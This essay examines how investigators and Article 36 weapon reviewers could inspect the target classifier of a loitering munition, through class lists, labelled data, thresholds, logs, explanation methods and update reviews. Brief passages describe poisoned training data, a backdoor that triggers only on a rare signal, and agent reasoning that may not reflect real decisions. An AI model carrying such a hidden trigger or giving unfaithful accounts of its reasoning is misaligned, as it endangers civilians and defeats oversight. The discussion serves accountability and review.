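A loitering munition might destroy a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes after its classifier gives the truck a score of 0.91 for "rocket launcher", above the threshold of 0.85. Investigators could then examine several kinds of record, some of which take an afternoon to read and others months.

The list of classes and their definitions is the easiest part of a targeting system to check, and reading it requires no technical training. It shows which labels the system can give an object. If the list contains "rocket launcher", "tank" and "car" but no farm vehicles and no "other", the classifier has no correct label for a farm truck carrying tubes. The wording of the definitions also matters, because that truck fits "a vehicle carrying tubes" but not "a vehicle that can fire rockets". However, the list shows only what the developers meant the system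 to match.

Labelling instructions and samples of labelled images show what people taught the model to count as a target. Suppose the training data contain 20,000 images labelled "rocket launcher", and an independent analyst checks 300 of them at random and finds that 12 show farm trucks. Then probably between about 2 and 7 per cent of the 20,000, or roughly 400 to 1,400 images, have the wrong label. A sample of this size can easily miss rarer mistakes. If ten of the 20,000 images were wrongly labelled, a sample of 300 would have only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

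A reviewer who knows the region can also look for what is missing from the data. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data don't sufficiently reflect local religious or cultural practices, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity. For this reason, software engineers shouldn't be the only people who examine the images.

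The software's thresholds and rules of engagement determine how high a score must be, and what other conditions must be met, before the weapon strikes. The rules might confine strikes to a certain area or forbid them when the sensor detects people nearby. Investigators can read these settings directly, and their history may matter as much as their current values. If someone lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 a week before the strike, the weapon would not have attacked the truck under the old setting. The records should show who approved the change and why.

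A reviewer can learn from test records how often the system makes each kind of error, and in which conditions, if the testers counted each kind separately. If the tests included six trucks carrying pipes and the system matched three of them to a target, the error was foreseeable, and investigators would want to know who saw that result before launch. Shaya recommends publishing three results beside any accuracy figure for radar recognition: accuracy with the vehicle removed, accuracy with only the vehicle visible, and the gap between the radar angles in training and testing. The first two could help a reviewer spot shortcut learning, but the developer has to train extra networks to produce them.

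### Logs and the trail back to the data

The engagement log records what happened on the day. For the truck, it would ideally contain the image the classifier received, the scores for every class, the threshold, the software version, the time and position, and any operator commands. The scores for the other classes show whether another class scored nearly as high as the one chosen. A log might show that the operator pressed the stop button two seconds before impact, too late for the munition to respond. The fault would then lie partly in the time allowed for stopping a strike, even if the classifier was also at fault.

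Since the munition destroys itself, it has to send the log before impact. A radar image of the size Shaya used, 128 by 128 pixels, is about 16 kilobytes. A slow link of 100 kilobits per second could send it in about 1.3 seconds, unless the enemy jams the link. A weapon that returns, such as a reusable drone, could store a log of the whole mission.

AI agents that plan or choose their own steps need much longer logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general and not weapons, recommends that developers record inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating system responsible for keeping their records consistent. But an agent's written reasoning is a kind of explanation, so investigators can't assume it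 describes how the agent really reached its decision.

It also recommends making logs tamper-evident, which is important when the unit that carried out a strike also holds the records. One common technique adds a short code to each entry, computed from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recompute all the later codes to hide the change, and investigators can detect even this if someone outside the unit has a copy of the latest code.

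An engagement log may identify the software version without showing the data and models that went into it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies American acquisition rules to an imaginary targeting programme and finds that the rules require continuous cybersecurity but don't spell out requirements for protecting datasets and model files or for vetting models from other companies. After a failure, the programme team might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy supplier. In the case of the farm truck, only records of where each image came from and who labelled it could help show whether annotators had mislabelled similar trucks by accident or an enemy had planted the images.

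### How explanation methods work

The trained model is the hardest thing to inspect, because nobody can tell from its parameters which patterns make it score an object as a launcher. Explanation methods are meant to show these patterns in a form people can use.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the score. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch, run the classifier again and note how far the score falls, then repeat across the image. If covering the pipes lowers the truck's score from 0.91 to 0.40 and covering the ground lowers it only to 0.88, the map will be brighter over the pipes. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes the patterns that the network detects in one of its late layers, weights each by its effect on the score for a class, and adds them to make a coarse map.

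The map shows where the evidence is but not what the model used there, which could be the pipes' shape, their shadow or the way they reflect light. Its resolution is also limited. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a study of hand signs, each cell of the map covered 16 by 16 pixels, too coarse to separate the fingers. On a vehicle 45 pixels across, such a map would have about three cells in each direction.

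Another approach is to find the training images most closely connected with the output. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, estimate each training image's influence from how a small adjustment that improved the model's performance on that image would affect its performance on the new one. They then make a heat map showing which part of the training image mattered. In their experiments on everyday photographs, the method identified training examples that had caused misclassifications and exposed shortcuts that ordinary heat maps had missed. For the farm truck, it might produce three pictures of similar trucks that annotators had labelled as launchers. Those pictures would be more useful to an investigator than a bright patch over the pipes, because someone can correct the labels.

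Some systems look up examples to help recognize a target. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes one that retrieves radar images of known vehicles for an AI model to compare with the new image. This comparison improved the model's recognition. An analyst can inspect the same images, but can't tell from them alone how much weight the model gave to each.

A concept test checks whether the model responds to a concept that a person can name. The tester collects images with and without launch tubes, for example, and finds the pattern in the model's internal numbers that separates the two groups. If strengthening this pattern raises the score for "rocket launcher", the model is sensitive to tubes or to something that tends to appear with them. The test covers only the concepts that the tester thinks to try, so a tester who tries "tubes", "tracks" and "wheels" won't discover that the model also responds to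 dry grass.

Developers can also build a model to be readable from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features, such as "tubes", "tracks" and "flat bed", and uses only those predictions to choose the class. If the model reports tubes on the farm truck, a person can change that answer to "no" and see whether the class changes. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and shows the matches as the reason for its answer. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) does something similar for radar by breaking the network's internal features into physical components of the reflected signal. With six components, its classifier receives only seven numbers, which people can compare between types of target.

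Developers can also fit a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to an opaque classifier's outputs and let reviewers read it. Marijan points out that such surrogates only approximate a complex model. If, hypothetically, the tree agreed with the classifier on 97 per cent of images and the classifier was wrong on 2 per cent, the 3 per cent on which they disagreed could include all of the classifier's mistakes. The tree might then show how the classifier handles ordinary vehicles but nothing about how it handles the farm truck.

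### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used. People can't judge faithfulness by whether the explanation looks sensible. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as a problem of confirmation bias, because an explanation can make sense to people without conveying what happened inside the model. A reviewer who expects launchers to have tubes will be easily satisfied by a heatmap that highlights a tube, even if the model relied on something else.

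In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for heat maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, which destroys what it has learned. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. Two established methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

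The Grad-CAM maps in the study of hand signs did pass these tests. They depended on what the network had learned, and when pixels were deleted from 200 test images, starting with those the map marked as most important, the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast as when pixels were deleted at random. This is good evidence that the maps were faithful for that network. But a hand sign is probably an easier case than a partly hidden truck, and a reviewer would need the same tests on the weapon's own classifier.

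The results of deletion tests depend on choices testers make. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether testers track the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. If testers replace the pixels with black squares, the score may fall because the model was not trained on images with black squares. The choice of which answer to track matters most when the model is wrong. To understand the strike on the farm truck, investigators need to know what raised the score for "rocket launcher", so they need to track that score rather than the score for "truck".

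A heat-map method that always outlines the vehicle in a military radar image would conceal a network's reliance on the background. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares several methods and favours its own partly because its maps locate the target accurately, but that is a virtue only if the network relies on the target. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can fall in the right place and be unfaithful to the model, or be faithful and fall on the background because the model uses the background. Earlier studies that Shaya cites found that networks relied on the background in the MSTAR images. In one, heat maps indicated that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy did so for six of the ten vehicle types. In another, hiding the background cut a network's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle.

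Researchers have also manipulated heat maps by altering images in ways people can't see. A state buying a weapon should therefore be wary of relying on explanations the seller prepared, and should generate some itself using images it chooses.

Investigators who have the logged image and the same version of the software can also test a suspected cause by editing the image and running the classifier again. The results for the farm truck might look like this.

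| Change to the logged image | Score for "rocket launcher" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Pipes removed | 0.22 |
| Field replaced with a road | 0.89 |
| Cab replaced with that of another truck | 0.87 |

In this invented case the pipes caused the match. The edits have to look natural, and the investigators would be wise to remove the pipes in several ways in case the classifier reacts to the editing. They could then go back to the training data. If annotators had labelled similar trucks as launchers, the developers need to correct the labels. If the only pipes in the data were on launchers, the developers need to add pictures of farm trucks with pipes. Commanders could keep the weapon away from farmland until the developers have retrained and retested the model.

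### When readable models are misleading

A model designed to be readable, whose explanation is part of how it reaches its answer, may still have these problems. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested six such models, known as concept bottleneck models, on photographs of birds and other objects. Most of them identified the named features correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, but heat maps suggested that they often relied on the wrong part of the image. On the birds, only about 26 to 40 per cent of the weight in Grad-CAM maps fell on the relevant part. On one of the other sets, where the parts were much smaller, around 6 per cent did.

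These percentages vary with the heat map method. Guided Grad-CAM gave 53 to 68 per cent on the birds, but it incorporates guided backpropagation, one of the methods that failed the sanity checks in 2018. A more worrying result came from a test without heat maps, which used artificial bird pictures with one feature swapped for another. The models recognised the new feature only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which was worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues think the models tend to memorise which features go with each species.

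A weapon's classifier could do the same. It might recognise a "rocket launcher" from the general look of a vehicle and then report "tubes: yes" because launchers in its training data had tubes. A reviewer would think that the tubes had led to the classification, when in fact the classification had led to the answer about tubes. Correcting that answer might therefore not correct a misclassification.

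Models can also pass hidden information through their named features, which researchers call leakage. A feature called "tubes" might take the value 0.71 for farm trucks and 0.74 for launchers, and the last stage of the model could use this difference even though it has nothing to do with tubes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested two designs for leakage and found none in its own but a great deal in the other. A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its named features. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored near zero because it bypassed them and predicted the answer from the image. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that features can fail to match their names without leakage, and that leakage can occur even when they do match.

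Prototype networks have a different weakness, which is that they can give the same explanation for different answers. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary network that detects a royal penguin's beak and classifies the bird as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47. In another picture, the network detects the same beak just as strongly but finds stronger signs of an emperor penguin than in the first, and it chooses "emperor" by 137 to 115. If the network shows only its best match, it explains both answers by the royal beak. For the farm truck, "it has tubes like this launcher" could likewise be true and still not account for the decision.

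Soria and colleagues propose adding evidence to the explanation until it guarantees the answer, so that every image meeting the same conditions would get the same answer. This would prevent the mistake with the penguins, but it wouldn't show that the answer is right. The stored parts may also be poor. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to converge on the same region of an image, so several apparently separate reasons may be the same reason repeated.

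### Does readability cost accuracy?

According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), the question of whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones is contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability. Defenders of opaque models often say that readable ones are less accurate, and *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on military AI and the law, argues that complex tasks and surroundings push armed forces towards opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the claim about accuracy in 2019, arguing that developers can usually make a readable model about as accurate as an opaque one with additional work (*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). That work mostly takes the time of specialists who know the subject, and for a target classifier these would include people who know both military and farm vehicles.

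Alshami and colleagues found that the answer depends heavily on the task and the list of features. They compared "hard" concept models, which pass on only a yes or no for each named feature, with "soft" ones, which pass on more informative numerical values.

| Images | Opaque model | Soft concept models | Hard concept models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
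| Objects (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

On the bird images, making the models readable barely reduced their accuracy. On PartImageNet, the hard models failed because their list had only 40 features for 158 classes. Even a model given the correct yes or no for every feature reached only about 12 per cent accuracy. The soft models did far better with the same 40 features, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that a plain yes or no doesn't convey. Relying on that information largely removed the readability that was the reason for using these models.

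Accuracy figures alone can't settle the dispute, because a seller could truthfully report a small loss of accuracy for a model whose explanations meant nothing. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) narrowed the average accuracy gap between concept models and opaque ones to between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent. But it also found that concept models could classify images well when their "concepts" were 512 random words.

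*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrids in which a readable model handles simple inputs and passes difficult ones to an opaque model. A weapon could instead hold its fire in the difficult cases or refer them to a person. If the readable model could decide on 60 per cent of real targets, the armed force would lose up to 40 per cent of its opportunities to strike, but someone could check the reason for every strike. That loss would probably be easier to accept for a munition used against launchers near farms than for a gun defending a ship.

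The size of the trade-off also depends on where testers measure accuracy. Shaya limited some networks to the area around the vehicle. These networks were not readable, but designers of readable models also restrict the evidence a model can use. Shaya's restriction slightly lowered accuracy in familiar scenes but raised it in new ones. A buyer who compared the networks only on familiar scenes would have chosen the one that did worse in new scenes.

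## Must a weapon review inspect how targets are categorised?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a weapon before adopting it but doesn't specify what the reviewer must see. Whether the review has to examine how the weapon sorts objects into targets and non-targets therefore depends on what the reviewer needs to know to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer could ask for the class definitions, the labelled images, the test records or the model itself.

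### How a review proceeds

Some states have standing committees to review weapons, while others assemble a group for each weapon or give the job to a single official. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser. He doubts that this would often work for AI, because they might lack the technical knowledge and have no expert to ask. Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand how the developers trained the system, the results of tests and computer modelling, and the weapon's likely effects. They therefore work with technical, medical and environmental experts, and sometimes with the manufacturer.

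Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, divides the legal assessment into three steps. The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary law already bans or restricts this type of weapon, such as the treaty on blinding lasers. If not, the reviewer applies the general rules against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe environmental damage. In the third step, which Boulanin adds for autonomous weapons, the reviewer asks whether the system can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

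If no rule settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan argues that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules and is not a test that a weapon can fail. Whether the clause is a test matters for weapons that target people, because a reviewer who treated it as one might reject such a weapon however accurate it was.

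American reviewers start with narrower questions. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough list three: whether the designers meant the weapon to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the reviewers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

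The duty to review begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. Buchan expects a fairly light review at first and a more intensive one during development. Starting early is especially useful for learned recognition, because developers can still easily add a missing class or collect more images.

A reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist for keeping the vehicle in the favourable conditions. Suppose its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent in those conditions and 4 per cent outside them. If a tenth of its encounters happen outside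 them, the overall rate rises to 0.49 per cent, almost five times as high. The reviewer might therefore also require software that stops the gun from firing above a certain speed.

A review produces legal advice, and someone other than the reviewer usually decides whether to buy or field the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja argue that if normal use is found to be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in the weapon's favour. If the finding is favourable, officials can still reject the weapon for technical, strategic or ethical reasons.

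### Which states conduct reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Buchan takes this figure from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, so it may be out of date, and other states may conduct reviews without saying so. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States.

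The resources required may discourage some of the others. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) supported legal reviews but warned that reviewing autonomous weapons would require considerable staff, money and expertise from several fields.

States that conduct reviews may publish their procedures but usually classify the reviews themselves. Australia published a guide to its procedure in 2024 and has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in 2025. Government experts presented their national practices at the Geneva meeting, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Participation has been limited. Experts from eight states took part in the 2024 meeting, according to its report, as quoted in *Weapons* on the blog barnoldlaw (2024).

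No international body checks the reviews. Goussac and Liivoja write that some states proposed one while drafting the Protocol, but the idea did not win broad support. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a reviewer examined a classifier's training data or only read the manufacturer's summary. They also can't easily judge how free the reviewer was to reject a weapon the reviewer's own ministry wanted. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists the independence of reviews among the main themes in states' submissions.

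### The argument for inspection

The argument that a reviewer must be able to inspect target categorisation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A review must judge whether the weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected use.
2. For an autonomous weapon, this depends on what will trigger a strike.
3. Tests can try only some of the things that might trigger one.
4. The choice of classes, labels, training data and thresholds determines how the weapon will respond to everything else.
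5. The reviewer must therefore be able to inspect those choices.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion more directly, inferring from the first premise that an autonomous weapon must be "understandable, predictable and explainable" so that the reviewer can anticipate how it will operate. The same paper also compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs. To judge whether a guided bomb is lawful to use against an enemy with countermeasures, a commander has to know whether GPS or a laser guides it, since false GPS signals can mislead one and smoke can block the other. The ICRC makes this point about users, but it applies equally to reviewers. It supports requiring them to know what kind of mechanism a weapon uses and how that mechanism can fail, though not necessarily every detail of the design.

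A weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests, but Buchan writes that its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain the results. He expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the state can't use the weapon lawfully at all.

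Buchan's fallback shows a gap in the five-step argument. A reviewer who cannot inspect a weapon can approve it for fewer uses instead of approving it blindly or rejecting it.

### Normal use and what triggers a strike

Lawyers widely accept the first premise, but it has limits. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, states are not expected to foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Enemy deception, however, such as decoys and disguised vehicles, is normal in war, so a reviewer should count it as part of the weapon's expected use.

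A stronger objection is that distinction and proportionality depend on circumstances that only the commander will know. Buchan agrees that commanders usually make these judgements, but he wants the reviewer to determine whether the weapon makes compliance harder. One reason, from Boulanin, is that a soldier with a rifle chooses the target, whereas the lawful use of an automated weapon depends primarily on how the system functions. Its commander can't judge an attack properly without knowing what the weapon tends to match, and a reviewer with access to the developers is better placed to find out. Even the narrower American questions require some of this knowledge, because a lawyer can't say whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate without some idea of what sets it off.

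How much the second premise matters depends on where the weapon will be used. Suppose a weapon's classifier sometimes mistakes ferries for landing craft. If the state will use the weapon only in waters that no ferry can reach, the mistake is unlikely to harm civilians, so the reviewer could approve it for those waters while knowing little about how it recognises ships. For a busy strait, the reviewer would need to know much more. The conclusion should therefore be that a reviewer must either inspect the categorisation or restrict the weapon to places where its mistakes matter little.

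The restriction has to be realistic, though. A reviewer who relies on empty waters needs evidence that they will stay empty for as long as the weapon is active. If a hospital ship might enter, the reviewer has to find out how the weapon would classify it.

### Are good test results enough?

An obvious reply to the third premise is that testers don't need to try everything. A fair sample can put an upper bound on the likely error rate, as it does for many other products. Buchan's remark about luck is too sweeping in this respect. If a weapon wrongly matched 1 per cent of harmless objects, its chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a false match would be about one in 12 trillion. Nobody should attribute such a record to luck, even if they can't explain how the weapon achieved it.

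Buchan's worry is justified where a model relies on the background to identify targets, as Shaya's radar networks partly did, because such a model may pass every trial in a desert and fail in a forest.

A reviewer must see what the trials included to judge how far good test results generalise. If testers had used the same four lorries in all 3,000 trials, for example, a report giving only the number of false matches would not reveal it. So even someone who thinks testing is enough must accept that reviewers need to inspect the test records.

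Records of the training data are also useful because models with equal test scores can behave differently in new conditions. If the records show that every launcher in the training images stood on sand, the reviewer can ask for trials on grass to test whether the model relies on sand, which inspection alone would not prove. Boulanin makes the related point that designers base software on a model of the world, and the system may react in unexpected ways when the world differs from that model. A list of classes or a collection of images lets the reviewer see part of what the designers assumed.

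The fourth premise is true of a classifier whose software is fixed, but it supports less than it seems to. The training data, training procedure and threshold determine how the weapon's classifier will respond to an object it has never encountered. A person with access to all three still can't work out the response by inspecting them. They would have to run the classifier on an image of the object, which is another test.

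### Soldiers, dogs and misleading explanations

Armies don't examine soldiers' brains before sending them into battle, and they have long used animals whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. A good handler can usually predict what the dog will do and recognise when it may misbehave, although neither the handler nor the dog can explain why it behaves as it does. Wood adds that he and his wife can tell apart at least six ways his own dog sniffs, but he doubts that a written explanation would teach a stranger to do the same.

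The comparison is a good argument for letting operators train with a weapon for a long time, but it is less helpful to a weapon reviewer, who resembles the stranger more than the handler. Wood expects even an animal psychologist to be worse than the handler at predicting a particular dog. When a state is considering a new weapon, it may not have any experienced handlers yet. If it does, the reviewer could ask how well they predict the weapon's matches in trials.

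Dogs and classifiers also differ in ways that matter to a review. A dog's faults affect only its own missions, but a manufacturer can copy one classifier into 10,000 munitions, which will all make the same mistakes. A software update can change a classifier's behaviour overnight, after its handlers have spent months getting used to it. And an army can at least ask how a dog was trained and how it behaved on earlier missions. The equivalent for a classifier is to examine its training data and test records, which is much of what proponents of inspection ask for.

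The comparison with soldiers is weaker still, because Article 36 applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, not to the people who use them. Unlike a soldier, an image classifier can also neither refuse to fire nor stand trial afterwards, so the state has to find out more about it before using it.

Wood objects more directly to reviews that rely on explanations. He argues that nobody can usefully check a weapon's explanations before deployment, because nobody knows exactly which objects it will encounter, from what angle or at what temperature. A list of explanations for every possibility would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the one that mattered. He also fears that explainability could become an "ethical check box", and that officials could then approve an explainable weapon even though no one can reliably predict what it will do.

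Explanations can also be misleading. Wood repeats an example from Cynthia Rudin in which a heat map shows the parts of a dog photograph that a classifier used as evidence for "Siberian husky". The heat map for "transverse flute" highlights almost the same parts. A reviewer who saw only the first map might conclude that the classifier had good grounds for its answer.

These are good reasons not to accept an explanation as proof that a weapon is lawful. They aren't reasons against inspecting class definitions, labels and thresholds, which record people's decisions rather than what the model did with a particular image. A label may be wrong, but the reviewer can check it against the picture.

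Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith, try to comply with Article 36 and set their weapons to avoid false positives even if this means missing more targets. A reviewer has to check these assumptions, and can check the last by asking for the threshold and the error rates on either side of it. Since much of a review takes place while engineers are still designing the system, the reviewer's advisers could also use explanations to look for faults, which Wood accepts as a use for them.

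### Secret designs and states outside the Protocol

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how their weapons recognise targets, since an enemy who knew the threshold and the training images could design better camouflage. But states also classify their reviews, so a reviewer with the right clearance can inspect a secret design without revealing it to anyone else. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker reason to withhold the design from the state's own reviewer than from the public.

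Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary rights can prevent companies from sharing information with states, even though they may hold extensive performance data that would help a review. A state has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It could make access to labels and test records a condition of purchase, or send its engineers to examine them on the company's premises.

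If the company still refuses, the buyer's legal duty remains the same. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews, which Buchan quotes, states that a buyer cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's view of the weapon's legality, or on another state's evaluation. Britain reviews equipment it wants to acquire even if another country's armed forces already use it. If secrecy prevents inspection, the reviewer still lacks the information that inspection would have provided. The buyer can run its own trials, restrict the weapon to uses that those trials cover, or buy something else.

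Some states reject the legal duty itself. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has declared that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel is not a party either, but it has called legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons. Few states are known to conduct reviews, which also makes it difficult to argue that customary law requires all states to do so.

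Buchan derives a duty to review weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also bind states outside the Protocol. The article requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it, and he argues that a state can't do this without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would not cover the early study of a weapon or its compliance with other branches of international law. McKee and Colclough similarly think that states' other commitments under the law of war imply a responsibility to assess new weapons.

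The dispute affects which states have a legal duty to review weapons and when that duty begins, but it has little effect on what a reviewer needs to know. An American lawyer who asks whether a drone is inherently indiscriminate needs much the same facts about its classifier as a Norwegian lawyer who applies Article 36. Even parties to the Protocol have no separate duty under its text to inspect a weapon's design. They have to inspect it only as far as necessary to determine whether the weapon's use would be lawful.

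### How much access the argument supports

The case for inspection is strongest for class definitions, labelling instructions, samples of labelled images, thresholds and test records, because a quick look at them can reveal what many trials would miss. Suppose a drone's list of classes has no entry for tracked ambulances, which make up one in 2,000 of the harmless vehicles in the area. A series of 1,000 trials with harmless vehicles chosen at random would have only a 39 per cent chance of including one such ambulance. A reviewer who checks the list for ambulances can notice the omission in a few minutes.

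There is also a strong case for letting the reviewer's engineers run the classifier on images they choose, at least if the state wants to use the weapon near civilians. They might try local buses, burned-out tanks or farm machinery that the manufacturer never considered. They don't need to see the model's internal numbers for this, so the company could keep the model on its own computer and return only the scores, provided the engineers can verify that the model is the same version used in the weapon.

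The case for inspecting a weapon's internal workings depends on the type of weapon. If a ship's gun categorises targets by a written rule, the reviewer should read that rule. A learned model's internal numbers are much less informative, but engineers can use them to generate explanations of the model's behaviour and then test what those explanations suggest. This is most worthwhile when trials have produced unexplained errors.

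Tampering is another reason to examine the internals. Buchan warns that attackers could alter a system during development so that it attacks civilians. If they made it misbehave only in response to a rare signal, ordinary trials would probably not reveal the change. Engineers with full access could check the software against protected copies for unexpected changes, though they might still miss a well-hidden one.

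The argument does not establish that a reviewer needs an explanation for every output, though the ICRC's and Buchan's demand for explainable autonomous weapons could be read as requiring one. If independent trials have measured a classifier's errors well and the state will use it only in the conditions of those trials, a reviewer can judge its expected effects without knowing the reason for each output. The further the proposed use goes beyond those conditions, the more the reviewer needs some other basis for predicting what the classifier will match. If no such basis exists, inspecting the model more closely won't help, and the reviewer should reject that use.

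Few lawyers can assess a training set, and Buchan doesn't expect them to. They need help from engineers who can, preferably ones who didn't build the weapon. A state without such engineers could ask an ally to lend some, but it would still have to make its own legal decision.

### When an update needs a fresh review

A review covers a particular version of a weapon and the ways the state expects to use it. If either changes, the earlier approval may no longer be justified.

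The ICRC requires a new review when a change in how the system functions affects its selection or engagement of targets. Buchan requires one after any "material" change to a weapon. In Buchan's examples, a drone made lighter and more fuel-efficient doesn't need a new review, but software that defends a state's own networks does if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's. According to an ICRC account, Belgium also reviews weapons again when a modification alters their function. In the US Army, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects.

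Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this. The difference may be small in practice for a classifier updated every month, since many of the updates would affect which objects it selects.

Applied to a drone with learned recognition, the tests proposed by Buchan and the ICRC would probably give the following results.

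| Change | Fresh review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe | No | The drone selects the same targets |
| New class of target | Yes | The weapon will attack things that nobody reviewed |
| Threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.85 | Yes | More objects will count as matches |
| New training images for an existing class | Usually | The model may also match other objects |
| Same software, but used in towns instead of desert | Yes | The expected use has changed |
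| New treaty that binds the state | Yes | The law that applies has changed |

New training images are the most difficult case, because armed forces may need to add them quickly. At a symposium in May 2025, American lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks to stop autonomous weapons from recognising them. Engineers might be able to retrain the software within hours. McKee and Colclough fear that the US Army's central legal office could not review such changes fast enough, and ask when retraining should require a new review.

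They suggest letting lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or letting a regional command review changes to a system that the central office has already approved. They also suggest a central board that could prioritise urgent cases, with AI software to help screen them.

If engineers retrain a weapon's software to recognise tanks with tyres on them, its intended use is still to attack tanks, but the new version might also match farm trailers loaded with tyres. Officials or screening software that considered only the update's purpose would miss this. Officials need to know how the update changes what the weapon matches.

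When the central office reviews the original weapon, it could allow a regional command to approve later retraining if the engineers add no classes, leave the threshold unchanged, and show that the new version doesn't mistake more civilian vehicles for targets than the old one does. Suppose engineers run both versions on stored recordings, and the new one correctly recognises 52 more tanks but also mistakes eight trailers for tanks. A lawyer and an engineer could find within hours that the update fails the agreed test, but only if the recordings included trailers loaded with tyres. Someone would therefore first have to ask what else in the area might look like the disguised tanks.

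### Software that only recommends targets

Targeting software that only makes recommendations is not an autonomous weapon, but Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Under a common definition, which Buchan uses, means are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Boulanin concludes that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information for targeting. On this reading, software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside Article 36.

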